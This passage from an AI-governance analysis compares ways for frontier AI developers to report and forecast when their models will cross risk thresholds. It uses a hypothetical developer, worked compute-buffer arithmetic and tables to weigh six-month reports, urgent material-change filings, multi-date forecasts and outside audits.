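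Fast reporting doesn't shorten the time needed to prepare safeguards. If the hypothetical developer reported its threshold crossing within four business days and only then started work on safeguards, they would be ready at month 17. ARI's quarterly filings have the same limitation because they describe the present. The urgent-filing rule also covers only the automation of AI research, so a sudden jump in hacking skill would need a separate rule.

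### Counting in compute or capability

A developer could report after a set amount of progress rather than a set number of months, as Anthropic once did with its sixfold buffer of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, such a buffer lasts

ln(6) / ln(*g*) years

If better algorithms give a sixfold gain each year and the company adds no computing power, the buffer lasts exactly one year. If training compute also triples every year, *g* is 18 and the buffer lasts about 7.4 months.

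If a rule counted only training compute, a company that held its training compute steady would never have to report, however much its algorithms improved. This problem is realistic because Bengio and colleagues found that the large gains in reasoning during 2025 came mostly without bigger training runs. ARI also calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants regulators to revise compute thresholds regularly. Counting effective compute solves the problem in principle, but if algorithmic gains are fiftyfold a year, the highest estimate, the buffer would last only five and a half months.

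Measuring capability directly is meant to avoid that calculation. The invented developer might report every time its model's task length doubles. But the model is already at the limit of what METR can measure reliably, so the developer might not notice the next doubling. The developer also needs to know how many months it has to build safeguards. Two doublings could take eight months or five, so it would still have to forecast the pace of progress.

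### Looking past the slowest safeguard

A regulator could instead set the horizon by the lead-time rule above. Companies would then have a reason to understate their lead times, since a shorter lead time means a shorter forecast. The regulator could check the stated times against how long similar work took in the past.

Forecasts over 15 months are probably less accurate than forecasts over six, but a developer deciding when to start building safeguards needs to know how likely it is to pass the tier before they are ready, not the precise date. The table uses the invented developer's distribution for its doubling time and assumes the same distribution would have applied six months earlier.

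| Date of the forecast | Median time to the tier | Chance of passing it within 9 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month −6 | 14 months | 10% |
| Month −3 | 11 months | 28% |
| Month −1 | 9 months | 50% |
| Month 0 | 8 months | 63% |

A developer that starts nine months before the median date has an even chance of finishing too late. To cut that chance to about 10%, it has to start 14 months before that date. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to look further ahead, even though longer-range forecasts are less reliable.

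A single long horizon would hide what happens along the way, so the developer should give probabilities for several dates. As of month 0, the chance that it will have passed the tier is under 1% by month 3, 21% by month 6 and 63% by month 9. A regulator that saw only the first two figures would miss the steepest part of the rise. Using several dates also produces more forecasts to score, although their errors tend to be correlated, because a developer that is wrong about the pace will be wrong at every date. The drawbacks are the extra work and the temptation for a company's press office to quote only the nearest date.

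### Planning without probabilities

A developer that doesn't trust any of its probabilities can look for a plan that works tolerably well in many futures. It might compare starting its nine-month safeguards today with waiting for the next report. The last two columns show how long it would have to keep its models below the tier.

| Task length doubles every | Tier passed | Start today | Start in 6 months |
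| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 months | Month 5 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | Month 8 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 8 months | Month 16 | None | None |

Starting work on the safeguards today reduces the delay in two of the futures and doesn't change it in the third. But if progress is slow, the developer will finish seven months early and may have designed the safeguards for the wrong model. The developer can weigh this drawback without deciding how likely each future is.

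Fist, Khan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to government in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they look for preparations that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. One area they choose is giving the government more insight into that research.

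This method's weakness is that whoever picks the futures largely decides the answer. If the table included a row in which task length doubled every 20 months, the developer wouldn't pass the tier for more than three years, and waiting would look sensible. The developer also can't score a plan that has no probabilities, so if it used only this method, it would never learn whether its view of the future was too optimistic.

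### Which combinations work

The table summarises how well each arrangement answers the four objections.

| Arrangement | Sudden change | Internal use between reports | Long lead times | False confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month report alone | No | Only at the next report | No | Partly, through scoring |
| Reports of material change | Yes, once someone notices | Yes, if the rule covers internal models | No | No |
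| Periods counted in compute or capability | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Horizon of lead time plus interval | No | No | Yes | No |
| Several dates in each report | No | No | Yes, if the last is late enough | Partly |
| Planning across futures | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, but nothing to score |

The best combination is probably a report every six months with forecasts for several dates, plus a duty to report material changes within days. For a developer like the hypothetical one, the last forecast date should be at least 15 months away. The regular reports would allow comparison and give early warning, and the urgent ones would cover surprises and new internal models. Planning for several possible futures is most useful for deciding what to build when the forecasts are too uncertain to settle the question. Periods measured in compute add little, though a large jump in effective compute could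 reasonably trigger an urgent report.

None of these arrangements removes the problem that companies report on themselves. Thorough outside checks are slow. According to Mother Jones, METR's assessment took four researchers 11 weeks, most of a quarter, inside Anthropic. A review that deep might be feasible once a year for each company, with quicker checks of the filings in between. Reviewers would also need a right to see the data, because their access now depends on each company's policy.
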